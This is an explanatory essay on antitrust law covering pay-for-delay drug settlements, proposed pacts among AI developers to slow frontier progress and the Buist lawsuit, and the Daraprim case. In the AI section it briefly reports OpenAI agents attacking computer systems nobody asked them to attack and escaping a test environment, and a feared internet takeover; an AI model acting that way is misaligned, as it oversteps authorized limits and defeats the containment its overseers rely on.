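Chief Justice John Roberts doubted this in his dissent. Companies that file on the same day all count as first, and in 2005 the average drug with such challenges had 11 first filers. He thought a patent holder known for paying large sums would attract more challengers. The AndroGel settlement shows that a patent holder can pay off several challengers, though Solvay faced only a few.

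Roberts mainly objected that a patent is an exception to antitrust law. A company that stays within the limits of its patent is doing what the patent allows, and patent law can deal with an invalid patent. He also pointed out that a company may be 95% sure its patent is valid and still pay a good deal to get rid of the remaining risk.

He was right that a large payment doesn't prove a patent is weak. If the patent in the worked example had a 95% chance of surviving litigation, the generic company would enter after nine and a half years on average. Delaying entry to year 10 would still earn the brand-name company an extra $400 million and cost the generic company only $50 million. Even a brand-name company that isn't risk-averse might therefore pay $100 million to protect such a patent.

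But buyers in this case still lose a 5% chance of ten years of lower prices. The majority saw losing that chance as the harm. Roberts replied that a patent is either valid or invalid from the start, whatever the companies believe about it. If a patent holder paid off one challenger and later defeated another in the Supreme Court, the first settlement could still be unlawful, even though the patent had been valid all along. The two sides disagree about whether antitrust law should protect a chance of competition before anyone knows whether patent law would have allowed that competition.

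Roberts also predicted fewer settlements and fewer patent challenges, since a generic company that cannot settle for cash has less to gain from filing. In the worked example, the generic company expects $500 million from litigation and $1.2 billion from the settlement, so a ban on payments would make a challenge less attractive. But buyers benefit from a challenge only if it brings the generic to market sooner, so they gain nothing from extra challenges that end in a payment and a late entry date.

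### Payments that don't look like payments

After *Actavis*, a company that wanted to reward a challenger had good reason to avoid paying cash. In *10 Years after Actavis, the Cases that Follow Tell a Story*, Shotlander, Vakharia and colleagues list the alternatives that plaintiffs have alleged. One brand-name company allegedly gave a challenger $12 million worth of its own product free every month. Another accepted $40 million to settle a damages claim that could have been worth about $390 million. Others bought ingredients at inflated prices or gave the challenger rights to a different drug.

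A common form is a promise by the brand-name company not to launch an "authorized generic", which is a generic version it sells under its own FDA approval. The first challenger's 180 days of protection do not block authorized generics, so the promise gives the challenger the generic market to itself for that period and lets it charge more. The promise involves no cash but may be worth a great deal. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that such promises can count as payments.

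Shotlander and colleagues counted 35 drugs that led to reverse-payment lawsuits in the decade after *Actavis*. The FTC had won one case and settled four. Private plaintiffs had won none, lost seven, and settled more than twenty at least in part.

Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the FTC because they must prove that the settlement delayed the generic and cost them money. In a case about the heartburn drug Nexium, the jury found that the payment was large and unjustified but that the generic would not have arrived any earlier without it, so the buyers got nothing. Proving an earlier date often means arguing over who would have won the patent case, so many private suits now involve the second patent trial that the Supreme Court hoped to avoid.

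### The Bystolic case

Some buyers who sue over these settlements never get to trial. In 2024, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of *In re Bystolic Antitrust Litigation*, a case about a blood pressure drug made by Forest Laboratories. Seven generic companies had challenged Forest's patent. Forest settled with all of them in 2012 and 2013, and they agreed not to sell their versions until September 17, 2021, three months before the patent expired.

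Around the same time, Forest made business deals with the challengers. It allegedly had to pay Hetero at least $37.5 million for the drug's active ingredient, although another supplier had agreed seven months earlier to provide all Forest needed. It agreed to pay Torrent up to $17 million for ten patents on a possible new drug, none of which the United States had yet granted. It also arranged for Alkem and Indchemie to supply finished tablets, at an alleged cost of at least $20 million. Forest's lawyers called these arrangements "side deals" in emails.

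The judges thought all of this had ordinary explanations. Forest had warned its investors that it depended on single suppliers, so it might sensibly want a second one for a billion-dollar drug. The contract with Hetero also lowered the price if another supplier offered a better one. To continue their case, the buyers needed facts suggesting that Forest had overpaid, but the judges found only speculation. They did not decide whether the payments were large.

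The entry date deserves more suspicion than it received. When the first companies settled, the patent had about nine years left, and the settlement let the generics enter only for the last three months. If the date reflected only the patent's chances in court, as in the worked example, the companies must have thought the patent about 97% likely to survive. The figure would still be above 95% if a court ruling had taken another three years. Forest's patent may have been that strong, but if it wasn't, something else persuaded seven challengers to wait.

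Overpayment was hard for the buyers to show because the best evidence, such as internal estimates of what the supplies were worth, is usually in the companies' files, which plaintiffs generally can't see until they survive a motion to dismiss. The FTC supported the buyers in court, but it had investigated the settlements itself and decided not to sue, which somewhat weakens the buyers' case.

### The Amitiza verdict

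In May 2026 a jury in Massachusetts reached the opposite result in a case about Amitiza, a constipation drug, and ordered the Japanese company Takeda to pay $884.9 million. Bloomberg Government's *Takeda Hit With $885 Million Verdict in Pay-for-Delay Case* (2026) describes the verdict as the first trial win for private plaintiffs with pay-for-delay claims.

Takeda had sued Par, one of the companies from the AndroGel case, and settled in 2014. Par agreed to wait until January 1, 2021 to launch its own generic. The law firm Katten explains that the alleged payment was hidden in a royalty. Par would give Takeda 50% of its gross profit as long as it sold the only generic, 15% if one more generic entered, and nothing if two or more did. The settlement expressly let Takeda launch an authorized generic, but the plaintiffs argued that the royalty terms made this so unattractive that they amounted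 to a promise not to launch one.

If Par earned a profit of $100 million a year as the only generic seller, Takeda would receive $50 million in royalties. If Takeda launched its own generic and Par's profit fell to $40 million, the royalty would drop to 15% of that, or $6 million. Takeda would then have to earn more than $44 million from its own generic to come out ahead. A royalty that declines with competition can be legitimate, because a generic seller with more rivals can afford to pay less. The jury nevertheless found that Takeda had implicitly agreed not to compete, and that the arrangement was a large and unjustified payment.

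It also found that without the settlement, a generic would have arrived in April 2018. That is a delay of 33 months, close to the three years in the worked example. The law triples damages for wholesalers and retailers, but not automatically for health plans, so Takeda could owe about $2.5 billion.

The verdict isn't final. Takeda said in June that it expected the trial court's judgment in the second half of 2026 and would appeal. Law360's *Takeda Can't Decertify Amitiza Class After $885M Jury Loss* reports that the court has since refused to decertify one class of buyers. If the verdict survives, companies will have to examine what a settlement's terms encourage them to do, as well as what they promise in writing.

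### The defense that the generic came early

Takeda (2026) said in its statement on the verdict that the settlement let Par start selling more than six years before the patents would have expired. Solvay and Forest could make the same defense, since their settlements allowed generic sales 65 months and three months before expiry. The defense has some force because a generic company that loses in court may have to wait until the patent expires, while a settlement guarantees buyers an earlier date.

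This defense is incomplete because it compares the settlement with only one possible result of the lawsuit. In the worked example, the generic enters at year 8, which is two years before the patent expires but three years later than buyers could expect on average from litigation. The defense works only if the patent was strong enough to justify that date, or if something else would have kept the generic out.

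Takeda has an argument of the second kind. Par could start selling in January 2021 only because the settlement let it sell an authorized generic, and the FDA did not approve Par's own version until seventeen months later. Courts have dismissed other cases, reasoning that the lack of FDA approval, not the settlement, kept the generic off the market. Plaintiffs reply that a company with a guaranteed entry date has less reason to hurry its application, so the settlement may have slowed the approval. Shotlander and colleagues note that several courts, including the one in the Amitiza case, found this plausible enough to let the plaintiffs continue.

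The settlement over the painkiller Opana ER is probably the best example for the defense. The drug's maker, Endo, obtained more patents after it settled with the generic company Impax, and used them successfully against other challengers. Endo argued that only the settlement had made a generic possible. A jury in the private case found that Endo had made a reverse payment but that the settlement was not unreasonably anticompetitive. The FTC won its own case, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2021 that the companies could have settled without the payment. Both results are defensible, because buyers may have been lucky that the settlement covered Endo's later patents, but the companies didn't need a payment to include those patents.

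### California and Europe

California has made these settlements harder to defend. Under AB 824, in force since 2020, courts presume that a settlement is anticompetitive if the generic company receives anything of value and agrees to hold back its product. A promise not to launch an authorized generic counts as something of value. The companies can rebut this presumption by showing that they exchanged goods or services at a fair price, or that the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. They can also settle on an early entry date alone, or pay a limited amount for saved legal costs.

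The law also bars judges and juries from assuming that a settlement helps competition just because the generic enters before the patent expires. If it had applied to the Bystolic settlements, Forest would have had the burden of proving that its supply contracts were worth the price, rather than the buyers having to prove that they weren't.

A trade group for generic companies argued that California's law regulated business in other states, and in 2022 a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against settlements made outside California. Few large drug settlements need to be made in the state, so most companies can probably avoid the law.

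European law is stricter than *Actavis*. The European Commission can treat an agreement as a restriction of competition "by object", meaning it is harmful enough by nature that the Commission doesn't have to prove its effects. In 2013 it fined the Danish company Lundbeck €93.8 million, and several generic companies a total of €52.2 million, over agreements to delay generic versions of the antidepressant citalopram. Lundbeck's patent on the drug itself had expired, leaving only patents on ways of making it. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fines in 2021.

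The Court has also said that a settlement restricts competition by object if the only explanation for the generic company's net gain is that neither side wanted to compete. Saved legal costs and fair payment for services can still explain the gain, so the difference from American law is smaller than the labels suggest and lies mostly in what the regulator has to prove once those explanations fail.

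In June 2024 the Court largely sided with the Commission against the French company Servier over its blood pressure drug perindopril. In one agreement, Servier licensed a generic company, Krka, to sell in some countries while Krka stayed out of others, and the Court treated this as market sharing. An American appeals court had been more lenient in a case about the arthritis drug Humira, in which rivals could enter Europe earlier than the United States. A similar exchange of territories may therefore be riskier for a company in Europe, though the comparison is inexact because the patents differed between the two regions.

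### How much the settlements have cost buyers

The FTC staff study *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) gives the best-known estimate of what these settlements cost American consumers, $3.5 billion a year. Generics can cost up to 90% less than the original drug, so even a short delay is expensive. The study found that settlements with a payment kept generics out nearly 17 months longer on average than settlements without one.

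The law firm Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010) called the study "a political document" and said that the FTC wanted Congress to give it the ban it had failed to win in court. The FTC was certainly arguing for a position, but the 17-month figure also has a statistical problem, because the two groups of settlements may have involved patents of different strength. If companies paid mainly over weak patents, the true delay would be longer than 17 months, since those generics should have entered sooner than the others, and if they paid mainly over strong patents, it would be shorter.

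The evidence on patent strength is also mixed. Noonan (2010) cites an earlier FTC study in which generic companies won 73% of their cases between 1992 and 2002. The dissent in *Actavis* cites a later count in which they won 82 cases and lost 89, a 48% win rate that is close to the 50% in the worked example. Neither figure includes settled cases, and a patent holder has the most reason to settle when it expects to lose.

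In a 2016 working paper, the economists Eric Helland and Seth Seabury tried to get around this problem by using a disagreement among federal appeals courts before *Actavis*, which made settlements easier to defend in some places than in others. They found that patent challenges lowered prices and that settlements largely cancelled the benefit, for up to five years. Their paper covers settlements in general, including those without payments.

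In a 2014 working paper, Keith Drake, Martha Starr and Thomas McGuire found that a brand-name company's shares rose by about 6% on average when it announced a settlement that seemed to include a payment. Other settlements had no clear effect on share prices. Relief at the end of a lawsuit should have raised shares after both kinds of settlement, so the difference suggests that investors expected the payments to bring more monopoly profit than the patent alone would have provided.

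Companies seem to respond to what the courts allow. In 2005 two federal appeals courts ruled in favor of such settlements. Companies must file these settlements with the FTC, which counted none that included both payment and delay in 2004 and 19 in fiscal 2009. The next year it counted 31, on drugs with $9.3 billion in annual sales. The count was 40 in fiscal 2012 but only 14 in fiscal 2015, two years after *Actavis*, even though companies were settling more patent cases overall.

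It is less clear whether generics now arrive sooner. The counts include only payments that the FTC's staff could recognize, and a royalty like the one in the Amitiza settlement is easy to overlook. Durvasula and Ouellette found that the average time drugs spend without a generic stayed roughly constant over four decades, which gives no sign of a large improvement. But that average covers hundreds of drugs that never had a pay-for-delay settlement, so it could hide a change for the few dozen that did.

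## Agreements among AI developers to slow down

A pay-for-delay settlement sets the date when a cheaper drug can enter the market. The closest thing in AI is the discussion frontier developers began in 2026 about how quickly their own products should improve. The differences are large, since nobody has alleged a payment, there is no patent, and the developers say slowing down would make a dangerous technology safer. Still, antitrust law normally disfavors agreements among competitors to hold back their products, and it gives safety less weight than many people would expect.

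### From an open letter to talks between companies

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. High-ranking staff from several leading companies signed it, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

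Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), took up the idea on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

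Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to make their models safer. He did not propose to stop training models.

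The second step raises the antitrust problem, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. It also reports that a day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

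The companies have also considered a more permanent arrangement. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that President Trump approved a basic, voluntary framework under which AI companies would regulate themselves and potentially each other. In October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Musk's company, Meta and Nvidia were working on different versions of it. They had not agreed on a single design for a joint standards body, and the legal risk depends heavily on the design. A body that publishes a test for dangerous capabilities is much easier to defend than one that decides when its members may release a model.

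### Buist v. Anthropic

The first antitrust suit came on September 18, six days after the essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the plaintiffs in Florida and California.

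The plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. Subscribers would then get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies invented the safety concerns. They also accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down instead.

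Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a test environment. Even on the plaintiffs' theory, such a pause would be lawful if OpenAI decided on it alone, but it might be unlawful if OpenAI had first obtained a promise from Google to do the same.

There seems to be no reported ruling in the case yet, nor a public answer from the companies, which did not immediately respond when Huamani asked for comment. Their likely defenses are that they made no agreement, that no slowdown has hurt subscribers, and that any cooperation concerned safety.

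### Is slower progress a restriction of output?

Cartels usually raise prices or limit the quantity they sell. The subscribers treat the rate of improvement as a kind of output, which is less unusual than it sounds.

In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since the 1950s to delay devices that reduce air pollution. The companies settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over a similar agreement. They and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the others. The Commission treated the agreement as a cartel even though the companies had not fixed prices or quantities.

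The Commission accepted some of what the carmakers had discussed, including their work on a standard filler neck for the tank that holds the exhaust-cleaning fluid. So engineers from rival companies could legally meet and set standards, but they could not agree on how good their products would be.

These cases support the view that an agreement to slow innovation can be illegal, but they don't settle whether it is illegal when the innovation is dangerous. The carmakers delayed a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers say that slowing down would protect the public.

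### The evidence of an agreement

The plaintiffs have built their complaint almost entirely from public statements and press reports. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On this reading, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They also argue that if Amodei thought the companies needed a waiver, he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's decision not to wait shows OpenAI went ahead anyway.

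That last argument seems weak to the extent that it counts asking against a company. A company that wants to obey the law has to be able to say it is unsure what the law allows. Altman's remark is also ambiguous, because the work he said did not need an exemption may have been legal without one.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court case about telephone companies that stayed out of each other's territories, similar behavior by rivals isn't enough to get a section 1 claim past a motion to dismiss. The plaintiff must allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible. Three executives who praise the same essay could each have agreed with it independently. Lehane's statement is better evidence because it confirms direct contact between three of the four companies, but it doesn't establish what they discussed. Weeks of talks about how to test models for biological risks, for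 example, would not make them a cartel. SpaceXAI, which he did not mention, could have the easiest time getting out of the case.

*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists two further allegations: a working group that had operated since July and earlier discussions about an industry standards organization. ChatGPT wrote that analysis, so the allegations are best checked against the complaint itself. If accurate, they make contact between the companies more plausible, though again not an agreement on speed.

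A government case could require less proof, because the FTC's own statute lets it act against a company that merely invites a rival to collude, even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets, whose chief executive had used a conference call with analysts to set out terms for ending a price war. A public essay that asks competitors to slow down together somewhat resembles that call, although Amodei asked for government involvement and did not mention prices.

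### The difficulty of proving harm

The subscribers also have to show that they suffered a loss, which could be the hardest part of their case. When they sued, the alleged agreement was less than a week old. A month later, VandeHei and Allen still described all the companies as pressing ahead in "a frantic race". If no slowdown happened, nobody has paid too much because of it, and the subscribers could at most ask the court to prevent one.

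Even if progress did slow, a jury would have to decide what models the companies would otherwise have released. Buyers in the Nexium case lost on an easier version of this question, which concerned a drug that already existed.

The damages could still be large. Suppose the companies have 20 million American subscribers between them who each pay $240 a year, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber would lose $12 a year, and together they would lose $240 million, which the law would triple to $720 million. A company's lawyers would take a risk of that size seriously even if they thought the case was weak, and might advise against some harmless safety talks as well.

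### What would each company get in return?

Under *Actavis*, courts look at what the brand-name company gave its challenger. No one has identified a payment between AI developers. They are also rivals of roughly similar standing, and none is in the position of a patent holder paying a newcomer to stay out of the market. But each company might be rewarded by the others' restraint, in which case no payment would be needed.

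In a hypothetical example, two developers each have $20 billion in annual sales and spend $12 billion a year improving their models. Slowing down would cut a developer's spending to $6 billion. If only one slows down, it loses $10 billion in sales to the other.

| | Profit of developer A | Profit of developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| A slows down alone | $4 billion | $18 billion |
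| Both slow down | $14 billion | $14 billion |

Neither company will slow down alone, because racing is more profitable whatever the other does. But if both slow down, each earns $6 billion more than if both race. A gains $10 billion from B slowing down and loses the $4 billion it could have gained by racing ahead of B, and the same is true for B. Customers pay as much as before for models that improve less.

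People who favor coordination for safety make nearly the same argument: no company can afford to be careful alone, as the second row of the table shows, so the companies have to be careful together. An economist could use the same table to explain why a cartel is profitable. The profit is therefore weak evidence of motive. In a drug case, a payment far above the cost of the lawsuit is suspicious because an honest settlement would rarely need one, but a slowdown would save AI companies money whether or not it was honest.

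How the developers used the savings would be more informative. If both developers in the example put the $6 billion they saved into safety research, each would earn $8 billion, as in the race, and the commercial motive would disappear. Amodei said that companies should use the time for safety work, and the embedded evaluators he proposed could check whether they did. But he also wrote that a coordinated strategy would let companies do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to reassure competitors, but it would also be especially useful to a plaintiff's lawyer trying to convince a jury that the motive was commercial.

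The companies may not benefit equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had made a profit two quarters in a row. A slowdown that froze the ranking would benefit the leader most. This explains Anthropic's interest better than it explains why OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which would be stuck behind it, agreed so quickly. They may have wanted the savings, or they may have been worried too.

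### The problem of outsiders

The Hatch-Waxman rules give a drug company that pays off its first challenger some protection from later ones, but AI developers have no such protection. If a third developer in the example kept racing, it would take customers from both of the slower companies, and the slowdown would stop being profitable once each had lost $6 billion in sales.

If four American companies slowed down for a year and open-weight developers such as DeepSeek did not, the four could realistically lose most of their lead. A purely voluntary pact therefore looks like a poor way to make money, so willingness to join one would be some evidence that a company was sincere, provided it did not also ask for rules that held back everyone else.

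Amodei's plan includes measures against outsiders. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the third step as cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit what Chinese developers can buy. Amodei has a security argument for the controls that is unrelated to Anthropic's profits, but they would still reduce what companies lose by taking part in an American slowdown.

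### Why danger is a weak defense in court

If a court found that AI companies had agreed to slow down, the companies would presumably argue that unrestrained competition in AI is unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee, and could go to another engineer only if the two failed to agree. The Justice Department sued. The society replied that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people.

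The Court did not ask whether this was true. It explained that under the rule of reason, a judge considers whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and cannot consider whether competition is good in that industry. Congress had already settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The justices called the society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would practically repeal the law, since so many products can be dangerous. In 1986 the Court used similar reasoning against dentists in Indiana, who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies and claimed this protected their patients.

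An AI developer could argue that its case is different because the engineers restricted prices, whereas a slowdown concerns a product that might cause far more harm than any bridge could. It could add that the product's users might be happy to take risks that fall mostly on other people. That is a good economic argument, because competition gives customers what they want and does little for bystanders. But the people who cross a bridge usually aren't the engineer's clients either, and the Court still told the society to take its complaint to Congress. A lower court that followed the 1978 decision would probably tell Anthropic to go to Congress too.

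The decision is more favorable to agreements that improve a product. Customers may be unable to judge whether a model is safe, and a common test could help them compare models and give companies a reason to compete on safety. The companies could then argue that the test promotes competition, rather than that competition is harmful. They would have to show that the test served this purpose and restricted them no more than necessary.

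Much then depends on how they write the agreement. Suppose they agree that no model should go on sale until it passes a published test of whether it can help someone make biological weapons. Each company can still try to pass first. If they agree instead that nobody will release a new model before June, even a company with a safe model has to wait. A test that no existing model can pass falls between the two, because it is written as a standard but could stop every company from releasing a model. The September essay's phrase "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" could mean any of these.

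### What companies can already do together

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that frontier developers can do more safety work together than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that report a joint research venture to the government face only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they are sued, and courts must judge the venture by the rule of reason. AI developers could use the Act for shared research on detecting deception by a model. The Act would not help much with a slowdown, because it generally does not protect promises to stay out of other research.

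AI developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The companies describe what they plan to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue them. In July 2020 the department told Eli Lilly and five other companies that they could share information about factories for making COVID-19 antibody treatments, on the understanding that they would not discuss prices. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

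A letter gives limited assurance because it does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. A letter would not have prevented the *Buist* suit. The drug companies' plan was also easier to approve because it aimed to produce more medicine sooner. A request to approve slower progress would be much less familiar, though writing it would at least force the companies to state exactly what they want to agree on.

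Companies have also abused shared standards. In the 1970s an executive at a leading maker of boiler safety devices sat on the engineering committee that interpreted the relevant safety code. He and the committee's chairman helped produce an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and the company's salespeople then showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the engineering society that ran the committee liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. A standards body run by six large AI companies would be vulnerable to the same abuse, and giving votes to outside members would be an obvious precaution.

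### The dispute over an exemption

Congress can protect cooperation that courts would otherwise rule illegal, and some senators had tried to do this before the September essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year the senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat.

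A "narrow" exemption could mean several things. An exemption for exchanging warnings about hacking attempts or dangerous model behavior would carry little risk for customers. One that allowed agreements on training schedules or release dates would permit what the subscribers complain of. Amodei asked only for a waiver for conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The two requests need different justifications, and a person could reasonably support only the first.

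The official reaction in Washington was mostly hostile. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

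Ferguson's point about the combination is strong. In the example above, a pact stops being profitable once outsiders take enough customers, and rules that keep outsiders out of the market would remove that limit. President Trump objected for nearly the opposite reason, asking why AI executives wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can hardly both bankrupt these companies and protect them from competition, unless they hurt smaller rivals even more, so the two objections don't form a single case against the proposal.

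European officials also differed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them control the pace of frontier AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a more skeptical position from the Commission's competition chief. In the same article, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

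In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance, such as review letters, would be useful. One respondent warned of a long history of anticompetitive standards adopted in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against public safety. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear limits.

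The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the respondents itself, so their informed opinions may not represent the profession's. They prefer guidance, but if the respondent who cited *Professional Engineers* is right, an agency cannot use it to approve a real slowdown on the ground that it makes the world safer. Guidance can clarify which safety projects are already legal, but Congress would have to permit anything more. Even Hanley and Rao, who think the request for an exemption is a ruse, want safety talks to go ahead and propose a structure for them.

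### Limits set by the government

The companies could avoid most of these difficulties if the government decided how fast they may develop AI. A developer that obeys a legal limit is not making an agreement with its rivals, and petitioning immunity generally covers asking for such a limit. Amodei moved in this direction in November with an outline for legislation.

Informal approval would not have the same effect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the program and gone along with it. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant immunity by tacitly approving a scheme that Congress had not authorized. Trump's support for self-regulation therefore gives AI companies little protection under antitrust law. Amodei reports that the White House Accord on Super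 Intelligence also recommends embedded evaluators across the industry. If the companies go beyond such recommendations and agree among themselves on a pace of development, they would probably be exposed to antitrust liability.

A law is also better for safety, because it can cover companies that would never join a pact and a court or regulator can enforce it. But it could harm competition in a way that a voluntary agreement would not. Rivals outside a pact can keep developing at full speed and take its members' customers, whereas a legal limit would slow them down too. Incumbents might then keep both their savings and their lead. Whether they do depends on how the law treats developers that are still catching up. Challengers could close the gap if the law restricted only models more capable than the current best, but not if it limited how much any company could improve in a year.

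## Safety rules and safety claims used against rivals

A company can also use safety rules or claims directly against a rival, without an agreement to slow down or a new law. Some drug companies withheld something that a generic company needed to satisfy the safety regulator, and others exaggerated the danger of a cheaper product. Only exaggeration depends on doctors or officials believing the company's safety argument.

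### Daraprim

Daraprim treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can kill people with weak immune systems within a day of the first symptoms. It went on sale in 1953 and was no longer under patent when Martin Shkreli's company, Vyera Pharmaceuticals, bought the rights in 2015. Vyera immediately raised the price from $17.60 a tablet to $750. After discounts, it collected between $228 and $305 a tablet from 2016 to 2019, according to FDLI's *Federal Trade Commission v. Martin Shkreli* (2022), and that was still 13 to 17 times the old price.

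Charging a high price is generally legal in the United States, even for a monopolist. But a high price attracts generics when a drug has no patent, so Vyera needed another way to keep them out. A generic company needed samples of Daraprim to test that its own tablets worked the same way, and it needed a supplier whose active ingredient met FDA standards. The FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2023) explains how Vyera blocked both. The FTC wrote it as Shkreli's opponent, but on appeal he did not dispute the trial judge's factual findings.

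Vyera's contracts barred its distributors from selling Daraprim to generic companies and limited how much anyone could buy. A generic company typically needs 1,500 to 5,000 units of the original drug for its tests, which would have cost about $26,000 to $88,000 at Daraprim's old price and $1.1 million to $3.75 million at its new list price. When Vyera learned that a reseller had five bottles meant for the generic company Dr. Reddy's, its chief executive bought them back for $750,000, twice their original purchase price.

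Vyera also signed exclusive contracts with the two leading suppliers of the active ingredient. It paid one of them, RL Fine, almost $9.5 million, although RL Fine never supplied it with any. Vyera also paid distributors to hide sales figures from generic companies, but the judge found that this caused no extra delay.

Lack of access to samples and ingredients delayed Dr. Reddy's by 30 months and another company, Fera, by about two years. Generics arrived in 2020, and prices fell 27% in the first several months.

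In January 2022 Judge Denise Cote ruled that Shkreli had broken federal and state antitrust laws. She ordered him to give up as much as $64.6 million in profits and banned him from the drug industry for life. Vyera and its former chief executive had settled before the trial. The ban was unusual, but Shkreli had already used restricted distribution at his previous company, which raised the price of a kidney drug from $4,000 to $80,000 a year. He had also run part of the Daraprim scheme from prison on a smuggled phone. The FTC announced that an appeals court had upheld the whole judgment. In October 2026 the FTC and seven states asked a judge to hold Shkreli in contempt for trading drug company shares, according to The Washington Times (2026).

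The judge found that Shkreli's justifications for the closed distribution system were pretexts. The law firm Baker Botts notes that pharmacies had sold Daraprim safely through ordinary channels for decades, which made it hard to believe that tighter control was needed. A company with a new product has no such history, so its reasons for restricting access are harder to check.

### Safety programs as a reason to refuse samples

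The FDA never required Vyera to restrict the distribution of Daraprim, but it does require this for some dangerous drugs. Under a 2007 law, the agency can demand a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. Some of these programs only provide information to patients and doctors. The strictest can require certified prescribers, registered patients, or controlled distribution. Thalidomide, which Celgene sold as Thalomid, is an obvious candidate for such restrictions because it causes severe birth defects.

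Some brand-name companies used these safety programs to refuse samples to generic companies. *Forces influencing generic drug development in the United States* explains that they argued such a sale would fall outside the distribution channel the FDA had approved. Brand-name companies could also prolong negotiations over the shared safety program that a generic version of a covered drug usually had to join before it could go on sale.

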